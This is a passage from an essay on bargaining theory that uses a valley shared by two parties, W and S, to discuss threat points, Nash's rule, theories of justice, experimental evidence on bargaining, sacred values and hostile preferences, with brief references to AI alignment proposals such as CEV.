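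Both parties know that their threats will affect the final agreement, so each chooses its threat with that agreement in mind. On the frontier, one party can gain only if the other loses. Their interests are therefore completely opposed when they choose threats, even though both benefit from the bargaining that follows.

An example with money shows what makes a threat worthwhile. Suppose W and S can earn 100 by cooperating and divide it as they like. If they don't agree, S can leave W alone or blockade it, and W can keep farming or destroy the irrigation channel. Each cell gives W's payoff, then S's.

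| | S leaves W alone | S blockades W |
|---|---|---|
| W goes on farming | 30, 50 | 5, 45 |
| W destroys the channel | 20, 30 | −5, 25 |

When the parties can pay each other, Nash's rule splits the gain evenly, so W gets 50 plus half the difference between its threat payoff and S's. If both look after themselves when talks fail, W gets 40 in the agreement. If S threatens a blockade, which would make S lose 5 and W lose 25, and W makes no threat, S's share rises by half the difference between those losses and W gets 30. If W also threatens to destroy the channel, which would make W lose 10 and S lose 20, W's share rises to 35. Each party improves its deal by threatening anything that would hurt the other more than itself.

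Nash let the parties randomise over their threats, which ensures that the contest has a solution. *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Tesfatsion, 1975) gives conditions under which each party has a best threat without randomising, as S and W do here.

In the valley the threats can be far more destructive. Suppose S threatens to push W to −5, and would lose everything it has by doing so. A breakdown then leaves W with −5 and S with 0, and Nash's rule gives W 18.9 percent of the valley and S a payoff of 81.1. S still does better than it would if a breakdown left W with 3 and S with 60. The threat to ruin both parties is worth making because S loses nothing as long as W gives in.

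This depends on W believing that S would carry out the threat. Once talks have failed, S would lose 60 by doing so and gain nothing. Nash assumes that the parties can commit to their threats in advance. If they can't, many of the most profitable threats are bluffs. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. That is probably the more common situation between neighbours.

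Treutlein shows that bargaining from threats can leave a party worse off than it would be in the equilibrium where everyone pursues their own interest. W's 2.35 in the valley is an example whenever the harm would leave S worse off too.

### Two musicians with a thin wall

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) that this kind of reasoning could settle what is fair. He imagined two men, Luke and Matthew, who live on either side of a thin wall. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and both can play only during the same hour each evening. Each most wants to play alone, but Luke would rather have silence than have them both play, while Matthew would rather they both play than have silence.

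| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays. If 4 of Luke's points count for as much as 5 of Matthew's, this division gives the two men equal gains over an evening when both play. Gains are measured from such an evening because playing is what each man would threaten to do without a deal. Nash's rule, applied to the same payoffs and threats, gives Luke only one evening in 14.

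Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If failing to agree meant silence, perhaps because the landlord would confiscate both instruments, Braithwaite's units would reverse the division, giving Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. This would happen without either man changing his tastes or becoming more deserving.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. In his version of the two-musicians example, Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin, so dividing shares by threat advantage would let Matthew drum whenever he likes. Rawls thought that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo and that bargaining theory could not supply one, since it takes people's circumstances and preferences as given.

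Braithwaite set out to find the fair agreement, so it isn't enough to defend him by saying that Matthew can make Luke's evenings miserable and will refuse a proposal that ignores this. That defence is about which agreement Matthew will accept, and it doesn't show that the agreement is fair.

Rawls's own method removes threats by removing the knowledge that makes them possible. He asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their talents, wealth or position. A party that does not know whether it is W or S has no reason to favour a rule that lets S push W down to −5, since it might turn out to be W. The real S, however, knows which party it is. Rawls relied on people having a sense of justice strong enough to make them follow principles they would have chosen in ignorance. He also assumed, as one of the conditions under which questions of justice arise, that people are similar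 enough in their powers that no one can dominate the rest. This assumption holds between two musicians, but it is much less clear that it holds in the valley.

### Why a stronger party might accept a baseline it could lower

If S accepts 3 as W's baseline, it gets 17.4 less from the agreement than it could by threatening W. David Hume thought that when parties are unequal enough, justice gives the stronger one no reason to make this sacrifice. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but not by justice, and that they could have no property against us.

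Hume argued that rules of justice, including property, exist because they are useful to people who need one another's restraint. S doesn't need the restraint of a party that cannot hurt it, so W would have no claim to its 9 percent and would have to hope that S is kind. Humanity is a real motive, but it does not determine how much land S should leave, and S alone would decide.

W is not quite in the position of Hume's creatures. Without its help, 31 percent of the valley lies idle, so W has something to withhold as long as S cannot force it to work. Hume also recognized that strong parties can place others in this category too readily. He observed that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to think they stood in this relation to those peoples, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

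Gauthier tried to show that S has a self-interested reason to accept the higher baseline. His *Morals by Agreement* adds a proviso that forbids bettering one's own position by making someone else worse off than they would have been in one's absence. W's baseline is therefore what it would have without S, which is 3, and Gauthier's rule of relative concession gives it 23.1 percent of the valley.

Gauthier supports the proviso with a story about masters who hold slaves by force. Because force is expensive, the masters offer to stop using it if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain compared with slavery. But once the masters stop using force, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, since the threat that made the bargain attractive is gone. He concludes that rational people will comply willingly only with agreements that did not start from coercion.

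If holding W to 5.5 percent would cost S more than 17.4 in guards, spies and sabotage, S does better with the agreement that respects the proviso; otherwise it does better with coercion. Gauthier accepted this consequence, writing that between unequals one party may gain most by coercing the other, and that under his theory it would then have no reason to stop.

Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) treats this as a fault in the whole approach, which he calls justice as mutual advantage. In this approach, people follow just rules because they benefit from doing so. Barry argued that a theory that relies on this motive has to start from what would really happen without agreement, including any threats, and so offers nothing to people too weak to be worth bargaining with. If the theorist corrects the baseline first, the weak do better, but the strong no longer have the motive the theory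 depended on.

Barry preferred justice as impartiality, which holds that terms are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them once bargaining power is set aside. S has a reason to accept such terms because it wants to be able to justify its conduct to W. Many people have this desire, and it doesn't fade as W gets weaker, which is an advantage over Gauthier's account. On Barry's view, an S that lacks the desire would still act unjustly if it threatened W, but telling it so would not appeal to anything it already cares about.

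### The cost of preparing to threaten

Self-interest may take S further than Gauthier's argument does, because credible threats require soldiers and weapons even if the parties never fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, study two countries that each own some of a resource and can turn part of it into arms. If they go to war, they fight over everything that remains, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. If each starts with 100 units, each turns 50 into arms and can expect to end up with 50. If neither had armed, each could have kept 100.

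The countries can also settle peacefully, but if the settlement depends on what each would get from war, they still have a reason to arm before they negotiate. Garfinkel and Syropoulos compare Nash's rule with one that splits the total gain evenly and one that makes each side give up an equal amount from its ideal outcome. This equal-sacrifice rule depends least on the war payoffs. When the gains from trade are small, it leaves both countries better off than the other rules do, although they still arm somewhat. When those gains are large, at least one of the alternatives to Nash's rule supports peace without arms, while Nash's rule always leads to some arming. A rule that depends less on threats can benefit both parties, even judged only by what they keep.

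The settlement results assume two equal countries, but the war formula also works for unequal ones. If W has 10 units and S has 190, W puts all 10 into arms and S's best response is about 35. S's expected payoff falls from 190 to 121, while W's rises from 10 to 35. W has so little to lose that it would rather fight than be left alone. S would therefore have good reason to welcome a convention against threats.

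That result depends on a weapon being equally effective in either party's hands. If each of S's weapons is worth a hundred of W's, S needs only about 4 units of arms and can expect to end up with 181 units, while W can expect 4. S would then lose less than 5 percent of what it has by going to war. The saving that might persuade S to respect W's original holdings falls from 69 units to fewer than 9, and S would get part of that saving anyway by threatening war and then settling.

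### How far people use an unequal fallback

Laboratory experiments show that people often use only part of their advantage. In theory, when two people bargain over money, each person's payoff from the agreement should rise by 50p for every £1 added to their own fallback and fall by 50p for every £1 added to the other person's.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested this with 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen. Participants first earned their fallbacks by converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string. Some had longer strings than others but weren't told this. Pairs then bargained over £10. In the demand game, both people named an amount at the same time, and each received the amount they had named only if the two totalled £10 or less. In free bargaining, they had two minutes to exchange proposals.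 The table shows the combined effect and the results of Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment, in which the fallbacks were random.

| Experiment | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| 2013, fallbacks of 5–45% of the total | about 0.4 | about 0.6 |
| 2017, neither fallback above half | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 2017, one fallback above half | 0.70 | 0.82 |

In free bargaining, the better-placed person's fallback averaged 43 percent of the money, and the other person's averaged 26 percent. When they reached agreement, they got 56 and 44 percent, respectively. The gap narrowed from 17 points to 12, although in theory it should have stayed the same.

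Much of the shortfall comes from people splitting the money evenly. When neither fallback exceeded half the money, 54 percent of agreements in the demand game and 42 percent in free bargaining were even splits. When one fallback exceeded half, an even split would have given the stronger person less than their fallback, and the figures dropped to 5 and 8 percent. The free bargainers in this last group used nearly all of their advantage, and their 0.82 is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

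Risk aversion does not explain the results, because standard models of it predict a combined effect of 1 or more. Anbarci and Feltovich leave open whether people split evenly because they think it fair or because it is the obvious point of agreement. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that researchers more widely remain divided over whether bargaining experiments are broadly consistent with strategic self-interest or better explained by concern for others.

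Some earlier experiments suggest that people care about fairness, or at least about looking fair. In a 1982 study by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich review, some participants agreed to equal splits that paid them well below their fallback. They bargained face to face and had to sign the record together. In a 1985 follow-up, the favoured participants used their position more when they had won it in a game of skill and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, with the instructions having the larger effect. So a stronger party's restraint may depend a good deal on whether it believes others regard its advantage as legitimate.

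None of these participants could lower the other person's fallback, and the sums were small, so the experiments are evidence about unequal alternatives but offer little evidence about threats. They are also least encouraging for the valley case, because participants mostly stopped splitting evenly when an even split would leave one of them worse off than no deal. S is in that position, since it can farm 60 percent of the land alone.

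## Handling preferences that cannot be traded

The rules for dividing a gain assume that if a party loses something it values in an agreement, enough of something else will make up for it. This assumption fails for a non-tradable preference, because nothing can compensate for frustrating it, or at least nothing the parties have available. Five quite different situations fit this description, and they need different treatment.

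| What stands in the way | Example from the valley | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No common currency | W wants water, S wants timber, and neither has any use for money | Bargain over several issues together |
| An indivisible good | One bridge, which can stand in only one place | Draw lots or take turns |
| An absolute refusal | W will not give up its burial ground for anything | Take the burial ground out of the bargaining |
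| Incomparable options | W cannot rank more land under S's law against less land under its own | Count only clear gains |
| A preference about the other party | S wants W to give up its religion | Disregard the preference, or agree on a norm |

### Finding something to pay with

The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much a bargain can depend on whether the parties can pay each other. Alice and Bob must agree how to split 100 tokens or get nothing. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he can cash in all the tokens for $1 billion, and both rules then give each of them $500 million.

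Each dollar Alice gains costs Bob a billion dollars without payments, but only one dollar with them. When payments make the frontier a straight line in this way, the two rules give the same result, an equal split of the largest possible total gain.

Bob gets $500 million either way, so the whole improvement goes to Alice. He would do better if they divided the tokens before negotiating over money. If each already held 50 tokens, Bob buying Alice's 50 would create a further gain of almost $500 million. Splitting that gain evenly would leave Bob with $750 million and Alice with $250 million.

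One commenter objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. The post's author replied that the rates were due to luck, that the billion could not exist unless both parties agreed, and that if Bob had paid to get his rate, he should recover that cost before the split. Side payments make the total larger, but the parties can still disagree about who deserves it.

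Payments are little use to a party too poor to make them. If the parties have no good that both want, they can trade across issues instead, as Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists could. This works better the more issues they have and the more their priorities differ, but it is impossible with a single issue because they have nothing to exchange.

### Goods that come in one piece

Suppose W and S can build one bridge together. If they build it near S, W gains 1 and S gains 20. If they build it near W, W gains 4 and S gains 5. The feasible set consists of these two points and the option of building nothing. It is not convex, because no bridge gives the parties gains that lie between the two points.

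Neither of the main rules settles this choice. The two places tie under Nash's rule because the product of the gains is 20 in both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires each party to get the same fraction of its largest possible gain, but either bridge gives one party all of that gain and the other only a quarter.

A coin toss between the two places fixes both rules, giving W an expected gain of 2.5 and S an expected gain of 12.5. The product of these gains rises to 31.25, the highest any lottery between the two places can achieve. Each party expects 62.5 percent of its largest possible gain. Nash's assumption of a convex set relies on lotteries like this one.

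But the toss treats the parties equally only until the coin lands. Afterwards, one party has a quarter of what it could have had and good reason to ask for another toss. A lottery is worth its expected payoff to a party only if that party trusts the other to accept the result. If S loses, it may be strong enough to build where it likes anyway, in which case W never really had a one-half chance.

Some decisions also seem to require a reason. A judge who decided custody of a child by coin toss would probably offend both parents, since they expect the decision to depend on the child's interests. And a lottery is useless to someone who will not accept any chance of losing the thing at stake. In such cases it's often better to change what the parties are dividing. They could run a ferry that alternates between two landings, build the bridge near S and a market near W, or build the bridge near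 S and give W some land.

### A burial ground that W will not sell

In the earlier case, W has a payoff of 3 without a deal and S has 60. Suppose W also holds a burial ground on a hill whose building stone is worth 20 to S. If W keeps the hill, Nash's rule gives W 22.9 percent of the farmland, for payoffs of 4.79 to W and 77.1 to S.

Suppose W is willing to give up the hill, and losing it lowers W's payoff by 1. If S takes the hill, W's payoff is 10√x − 1 and S's is 100(1 − x) + 20. Nash's rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs of 3 and 60, which is (10√x − 4)(60 − 100x). This gives x = 0.36, so W gets 36 percent of the farmland, and the payoffs are 5 for W and 84 for S. Both parties do better than if the hill were left alone.

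Now suppose that W would not give up its graves for any amount of land. The same agreement then leaves W worse off than no agreement, because 36 percent of the farmland cannot compensate for the graves. A diagram that still gave the hill a value of 1 would wrongly show the agreement as an improvement for both parties, even if the arithmetic were correct.

Economists call such a refusal a lexicographic preference, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only for words that share the first. W compares two outcomes by what happens to the graves and considers farmland only if the graves fare equally well in both.

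Whether a real-valued utility function can represent this ordering depends on what W is comparing. None can if the agreement could preserve any share of the burial ground and W always prefers a larger share, however much farmland W gives up for it. For each share, the function would have to assign a lower number to having no farmland and a higher number to having all of it. The intervals between these pairs of numbers could not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as possible shares. But there are as many possible shares as points on a line, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that those points outnumber the rational numbers.

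If W either keeps the whole burial ground or loses it, a utility function can represent W's preferences. One such function is 10√x for the farmland, plus 11 if W keeps the burial ground. The farmland is never worth more than 10, so every outcome in which W keeps the burial ground ranks above every outcome in which W loses it.

The same problem arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that W has the graves and 9 percent of the farmland, and S offers a plan that would raise W's share to 36 percent but might destroy the graves. The extra land is worth 3 and the graves are worth 11, so a W that maximised expected utility would accept up to a 27 percent chance of losing them. Even if the graves were worth 1,000, it would accept up to a 0.3 percent chance. Any finite value makes some chance of losing the graves acceptable, so no finite value can represent a W that refuses every such chance.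 Its preferences violate the continuity axiom, which says that for any outcome ranked between the best and the worst, some lottery between those two is exactly as good.

Very few people can live by such a preference. An irrigation channel might have a one-in-a-million chance of flooding the graves, but so might W's own ploughing, so W's preference, taken literally, would require it to stop farming. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more workable alternative: keeping some values within a fixed range while maximising others. W could insist that nobody dig on the hill and that the risk of flooding not rise above its present level, and then bargain over land as usual.

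This treats W's refusal to sell the hill as a limit on the feasible set. The parties remove every agreement that transfers the hill and apply the dividing rule to what remains, which brings them back to 4.79 and 77.1. S gets 6.9 less than it would if W were willing to sell, but W does not owe S compensation for this, since S had no claim to the hill.

### Why a party might pretend to refuse

If refusals change the feasible set, a party can gain by inventing them. The table shows what happens if W would really lose only 1 by giving up the hill, but S believes whatever W claims.

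| What W claims | Who gets the hill | W's share of farmland | W's true payoff | S's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the hill would cost 1 (the truth) | S | 36% | 5.0 | 84 |
| Losing the hill would cost 1.7 | S | 39.8% | 5.3 | 80.2 |
| It will never give up the hill | W | 22.9% | 4.8 | 77.1 |
| It will never give up the hill or accept less than 36% of the farmland | W | 36% | 6.0 | 64 |

W loses a little by pretending that the hill is beyond price, because it misses a sale that would have benefited it. W does better by exaggerating the price, and best by declaring part of the farmland sacred. S still accepts the last deal because 64 is more than 60. Refusals to trade therefore deserve the most suspicion when they cover what the parties are dividing.

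S can use the same tactic. If S declares that it can never accept less than 80 percent of the farmland, and W insists on 36 percent, no agreement satisfies both. They go back to 3 and 60, and 31 percent of the valley stays idle, whether or not either party was sincere.

Sincere refusals can also conflict, as when both parties hold the same hill sacred. If each refuses only to hand the hill over, they can leave it as it is and divide the rest of the valley. If each refuses to sign anything that leaves the other in control of it, the feasible set is empty, and no dividing rule will help. They would need an arrangement that neither regards as surrender, such as separate hours of worship or a custodian both trust.

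A bargainer can't observe another party's preferences directly, but past conduct is some guide. A refusal is more believable if W turned down good offers for the hill before S arrived, or has gone hungry rather than quarry it. Refusing is easy for a party that expects to gain from it, so a refusal that has already left W much worse off is better evidence.

### What happens when someone offers money

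*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely significant, so its members must not compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

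In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy. The researchers also varied what the director chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought, and measured outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

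When the choice was between two boys, people were less outraged on average by a director who thought for a long time (3.18) than by one who decided quickly (4.37). When the choice was between Johnny and money, the pattern reversed, with average outrage of 4.48 after long thought and 3.23 after a quick decision. Even a director who saved Johnny provoked more outrage if he had hesitated (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51).

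If S offers W's leader a fortune for the burial ground, the leader may lose standing at home just by asking for a day to consider it. W's people might expect a quick, angry rejection, whatever the leader privately thinks of the offer.

The best-known field evidence comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed three groups in the West Bank and Gaza on their reactions to hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals. The researchers classified participants as "moral absolutists" if they said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise.

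Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, the participants were Jewish settlers, and in the basic version Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third added no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

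Money reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but it increased absolutists' anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Some versions promised a life free from violence as the extra benefit instead of money, and those also backfired. Symbolic concessions by the other side softened the absolutists' reactions.

| Group | Participants | Absolutists | Effect of a symbolic concession on absolutists |
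|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish settlers | 601 | 46% | Odds of intense support for violence multiplied by 0.25 |
| Palestinian refugees | 535 | about 80% | Odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack multiplied by 0.519 |
| Palestinian students | 719 | 54% | Odds of intense anger and disgust multiplied by 0.518 |

These are large effects on people whom diplomats might otherwise have dismissed. But the participants were describing their feelings about imaginary deals, not voting on a real one. The concessions were also not purely symbolic, since a settler has practical reasons to welcome the end of Palestinian claims to return. Ginges and colleagues partly answer this second objection by reporting that the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would work.

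Later results are mixed. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, recruited 1,418 Iranians online and asked about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. For some participants, the deal included $40 billion for Iran, and for others it included a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Among the 14 percent who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either the reward or the threat lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. In a second experiment, 579 people considered the same deal for nuclear weapons. Neither money nor threats had a detectable effect on the 13 percent who held the weapons programme sacred.

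The difference is hard to interpret. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the sacred value, so it could have missed a modest effect, and a direct test found no statistically significant difference between the two experiments. The drop in approval for nuclear energy was only just significant, on a one-tailed test. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), a smaller earlier study, also found that money increased disapproval, but it didn't separate energy from weapons. Ginges, Atran and Medin worked on all three papers, so these are not independent replications. The backfire effect seems real for some issues, but a negotiator can't assume that it will appear whenever someone calls a thing sacred.

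Other research suggests that sacred values are flexible. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who respond to a taboo trade-off with outrage often accept it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, a hospital that declines to spend $1 million on Johnny has traded a life for money, but if it spends the same $1 million on other patients, it has traded lives for lives, even if the budget is identical.

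So the feasible set for W and S may depend on how S makes its proposal. An offer of land for the hill may fail however much land S offers, but W may agree to talk if S apologises for an old massacre or gives up a shrine of its own. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

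A stronger party could abuse symbolic concessions. If S learns that a cheap ceremony will get it the hill when a fair price would not, it has a reason to hold the ceremony without meaning it. W would then have given up something it valued above everything else for an insincere gesture. So an agreement that W reaches after a symbolic concession still needs to be tested against W's considered view of what it has lost.

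### Options that W cannot rank

A party can also lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps in preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have them.

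The usual way to tell a gap in someone's preferences from a tie is to improve one option slightly. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra $100 in the country without political freedom would be enough to make someone choose it, but for most people it would not be.

One way to represent the gap is to give W two utility scales and say that W prefers one outcome to another only if it ranks higher on both. Suppose W now farms 9 percent of the valley under its own law, for a payoff of 3 on both scales. S offers W more land if W will live under S's law, which would subtract 1 from W's payoff on one scale and 3 on the other.

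| W's share under S's law | Payoff on each scale | Compared with 9% under its own law |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3 and 1 | Worse |
| 25% | 4 and 2 | Cannot be ranked |
| 36% | 5 and 3 | Better |

The definition of a Pareto improvement is now ambiguous, since "no worse off" could mean that W finds the new outcome at least as good, or merely that W does not find it worse. The weaker reading allows a series of changes to leave W worse off even though W judges none of them to be a loss. Suppose W has 30 percent of the land under S's law, and S proposes that W return to its own law with 9 percent. W can't rank the two and accepts the change. S then proposes 20 percent under S's law, which W also can't rank against what it has. If W accepts again, it is back under S's law with a third less land than it started with.

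The stronger reading prevents this by requiring that W consider each new agreement at least as good as the last. The drawback is that it gives W's starting point special protection. Every offer between 16 and 36 percent fails, even though W might have been content with some of them on reflection.

Bargaining may help fill the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, combines those judgments into a ranking as far as possible, and acts on that ranking. If people construct their preferences in this way, W may not know how much self-government is worth to it until someone asks. S should not supply the answer, because a party that has to produce a number during negotiations, while the other side suggests figures, may end up with a preference that suits the other side.

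### Caring how the other party lives

Some preferences are about the other party's life. Parents want their adult children to be happy, neighbours want each other's dogs fenced in, and people want to be able to correct an AI system that goes wrong. Among such preferences, the hostile ones cause the most trouble for bargaining theory, because parties who hold them get better outcomes under the theory.

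Nine Heretics and a Fanatic can bake 20 cakes if all ten agree. Each Heretic gains 1 from each cake it receives. If the Fanatic also cared only about his own cakes, Nash's rule would give everyone two. Suppose instead that he gains 1 from each cake of his own and loses 1 for each cake that goes to a Heretic. If each Heretic gets h cakes, the Fanatic's gain is (20 − 9h) − 9h, so Nash's rule maximises h⁹ × (20 − 18h). Each Heretic then gets one cake and the Fanatic gets eleven.

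His hostility has raised his share from two cakes to eleven, but it has not made him any happier, because his net gain is 2 in both cases. The rule compensates him with nine extra cakes for the pain of seeing the Heretics eat nine. If each Heretic's cake bothered him three times as much, he would get fifteen and a half cakes, and each Heretic would get half a cake.

This is still a Pareto improvement, and the Fanatic isn't threatening anyone. His dislikes are sincere. But if the rule rewards him for them, the Heretics can fairly ask why his opinion of them should reduce their share of the cake.

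The result can be worse when the baseline lets people act on their hostility. In a note quoted in the discussion of Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises a version of a proposal for an AI that would carry out a bargain among the considered wishes of all humanity. In this version, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if no bargain emerges. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for everyone else this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected payoff without a bargain is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. A future worth nothing would be slightly better, so the 1 percent could demand every resource in exchange for sparing the rest.

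Changing the baseline to one where nobody rules anybody removes that danger but exposes another. Cederborg argues that if some people regard punishing heretics as a moral imperative, they will not accept any powerful AI that lets heretics escape punishment, and there will be no Pareto improvements. The same can happen with the cakes. If the Fanatic would give up 25 cakes to avoid being party to any agreement that leaves the Heretics unpunished, even all 20 cakes cannot satisfy him. If the Heretics will not accept punishment, nobody gets any cake. One such person on each side is enough to block an agreement, however many others would benefit from it.

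Commenters on Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare and that people who call for eternal torture would probably change their minds on reflection. People of hostile faiths also trade with one another every day, which suggests that most of them give their hostility only limited weight. These are good reasons to expect two particular groups to reach an agreement, but weaker reasons to expect one that must satisfy billions of people, because each person then has a veto.

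Cederborg proposes counting a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. The Fanatic's resentment of the Heretics' cakes would then not count, and everyone would get two cakes. Harsanyi likewise excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice from his sum of utilities.

A filter this simple would exclude too much. It would exclude my neighbour's wish that I stop beating my dog, because that wish is about me, does not express concern for my well-being, and is not one I would approve of counting. One could repair the rule by counting concern for the dog, but someone must then decide whose well-being matters and which wishes express concern for it. For example, the Fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment is good for a Heretic's soul, so the wish to punish might count as concern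 for the Heretic.

The filter can also rule out agreements that both parties want. Amartya Sen proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) and illustrated it with a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the prude declines and the libertine reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it. Protecting people's control over their own lives therefore sometimes means passing up a Pareto improvement that depends on their preferences about each other's choices.

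### Agreeing on norms instead of adding up preferences

Because of difficulties like these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems serving many people should not try to satisfy those people's combined preferences. The combined preferences may not reflect what is good for anyone or what anyone could accept. Combining preferences also gives people a reason to misreport them, as W does when it exaggerates the value of the hill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system might play, and that the system follow them.

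W and S could use the same approach. Before dividing any land, they might agree not to dig up each other's graves or interfere with each other's worship. They wouldn't need to compare the value of the graves with that of the farmland, or to have the same reasons for agreeing. W might accept the norm about graves on religious grounds, and S because it has graves of its own. Under a norm of religious freedom, the Fanatic's feelings about the Heretics would not affect how many cakes they get.

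But the parties still have to bargain over which norms to adopt. S might prefer a norm that protects only marked graves, because its own are marked and W's are not. A Fanatic who values punishing Heretics above any amount of cake has no more reason to accept religious freedom than a deal about cake. Norms help most when each party can imagine needing their protection, which is less likely when one party is much stronger.

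Economists reply instead that people trade off most of what they call priceless. Resources are scarce, so every health service leaves some patients untreated. Parents who would not sell a child's life for any sum still drive their children to parties, accepting a small risk of death for an afternoon's fun. As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, a community that calls a value infinite may not treat it that way when it has to choose. If W lets cattle graze near its graves, it accepts some risk to the graves in exchange for milk, and S could reasonably infer that W places a finite value on them.

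The inference is sound for lotteries. W's behaviour is inconsistent with a strictly lexicographic preference, and the sensible response is to keep the risk to the graves below some tolerable level. But it doesn't follow that W would sell. A parent who drives a child to a party accepts some risk to the child, but would be horrified if a stranger offered cash to expose the child to the same risk. Tetlock and colleagues explain such reactions by what philosophers call constitutive incommensurability. Being a parent or a friend partly consists in refusing to put the relationship up for sale, so someone who names a price for it has already given up part of the relationship.

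On this account, W cares how it loses the hill as well as whether it does. Losing some graves to a flood and selling them to a quarry are different outcomes, even if the same number of graves disappear. A diagram that records only land and graves would show them as the same outcome. S therefore can't work out a price for the hill from the risks W takes with it. S can learn whether W would sell only by asking, which may itself give offence.

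## Answering threats and rival standards of fairness

Suppose W and S each propose a division they sincerely think is fair. W farmed 9 percent of the valley before S arrived, so it measures its gain from a payoff of 3, and Nash's rule gives it 22.9 percent. S says it could have taken W's fields but chose not to, so it measures W's gain from 0, and the same rule gives W 13.3 percent. If both insist, W's payoff stays at 3 and S's at 60, and 31 percent of the valley lies idle, although either proposal would leave both better off.

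W could give in, since 13.3 percent of the valley is worth 3.65 to it. But if S knows that W will accept anything worth more than 3, S can offer 10 percent next time, or even 9.1 percent. If W instead refuses everything below 22.9 percent, it loses the whole gain whenever S sincerely disagrees about what is fair. W needs a response that saves some of the gain without making unfair offers profitable for S.

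### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for such a response in a game of four rounds. In each round, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8. Suppose one player proposes to defect in one round while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 14 and 9. The second player would gain by accepting if the alternative is that both defect throughout, since 9 is more than 8. But anyone who can predict that this player will accept has no reason to offer more.

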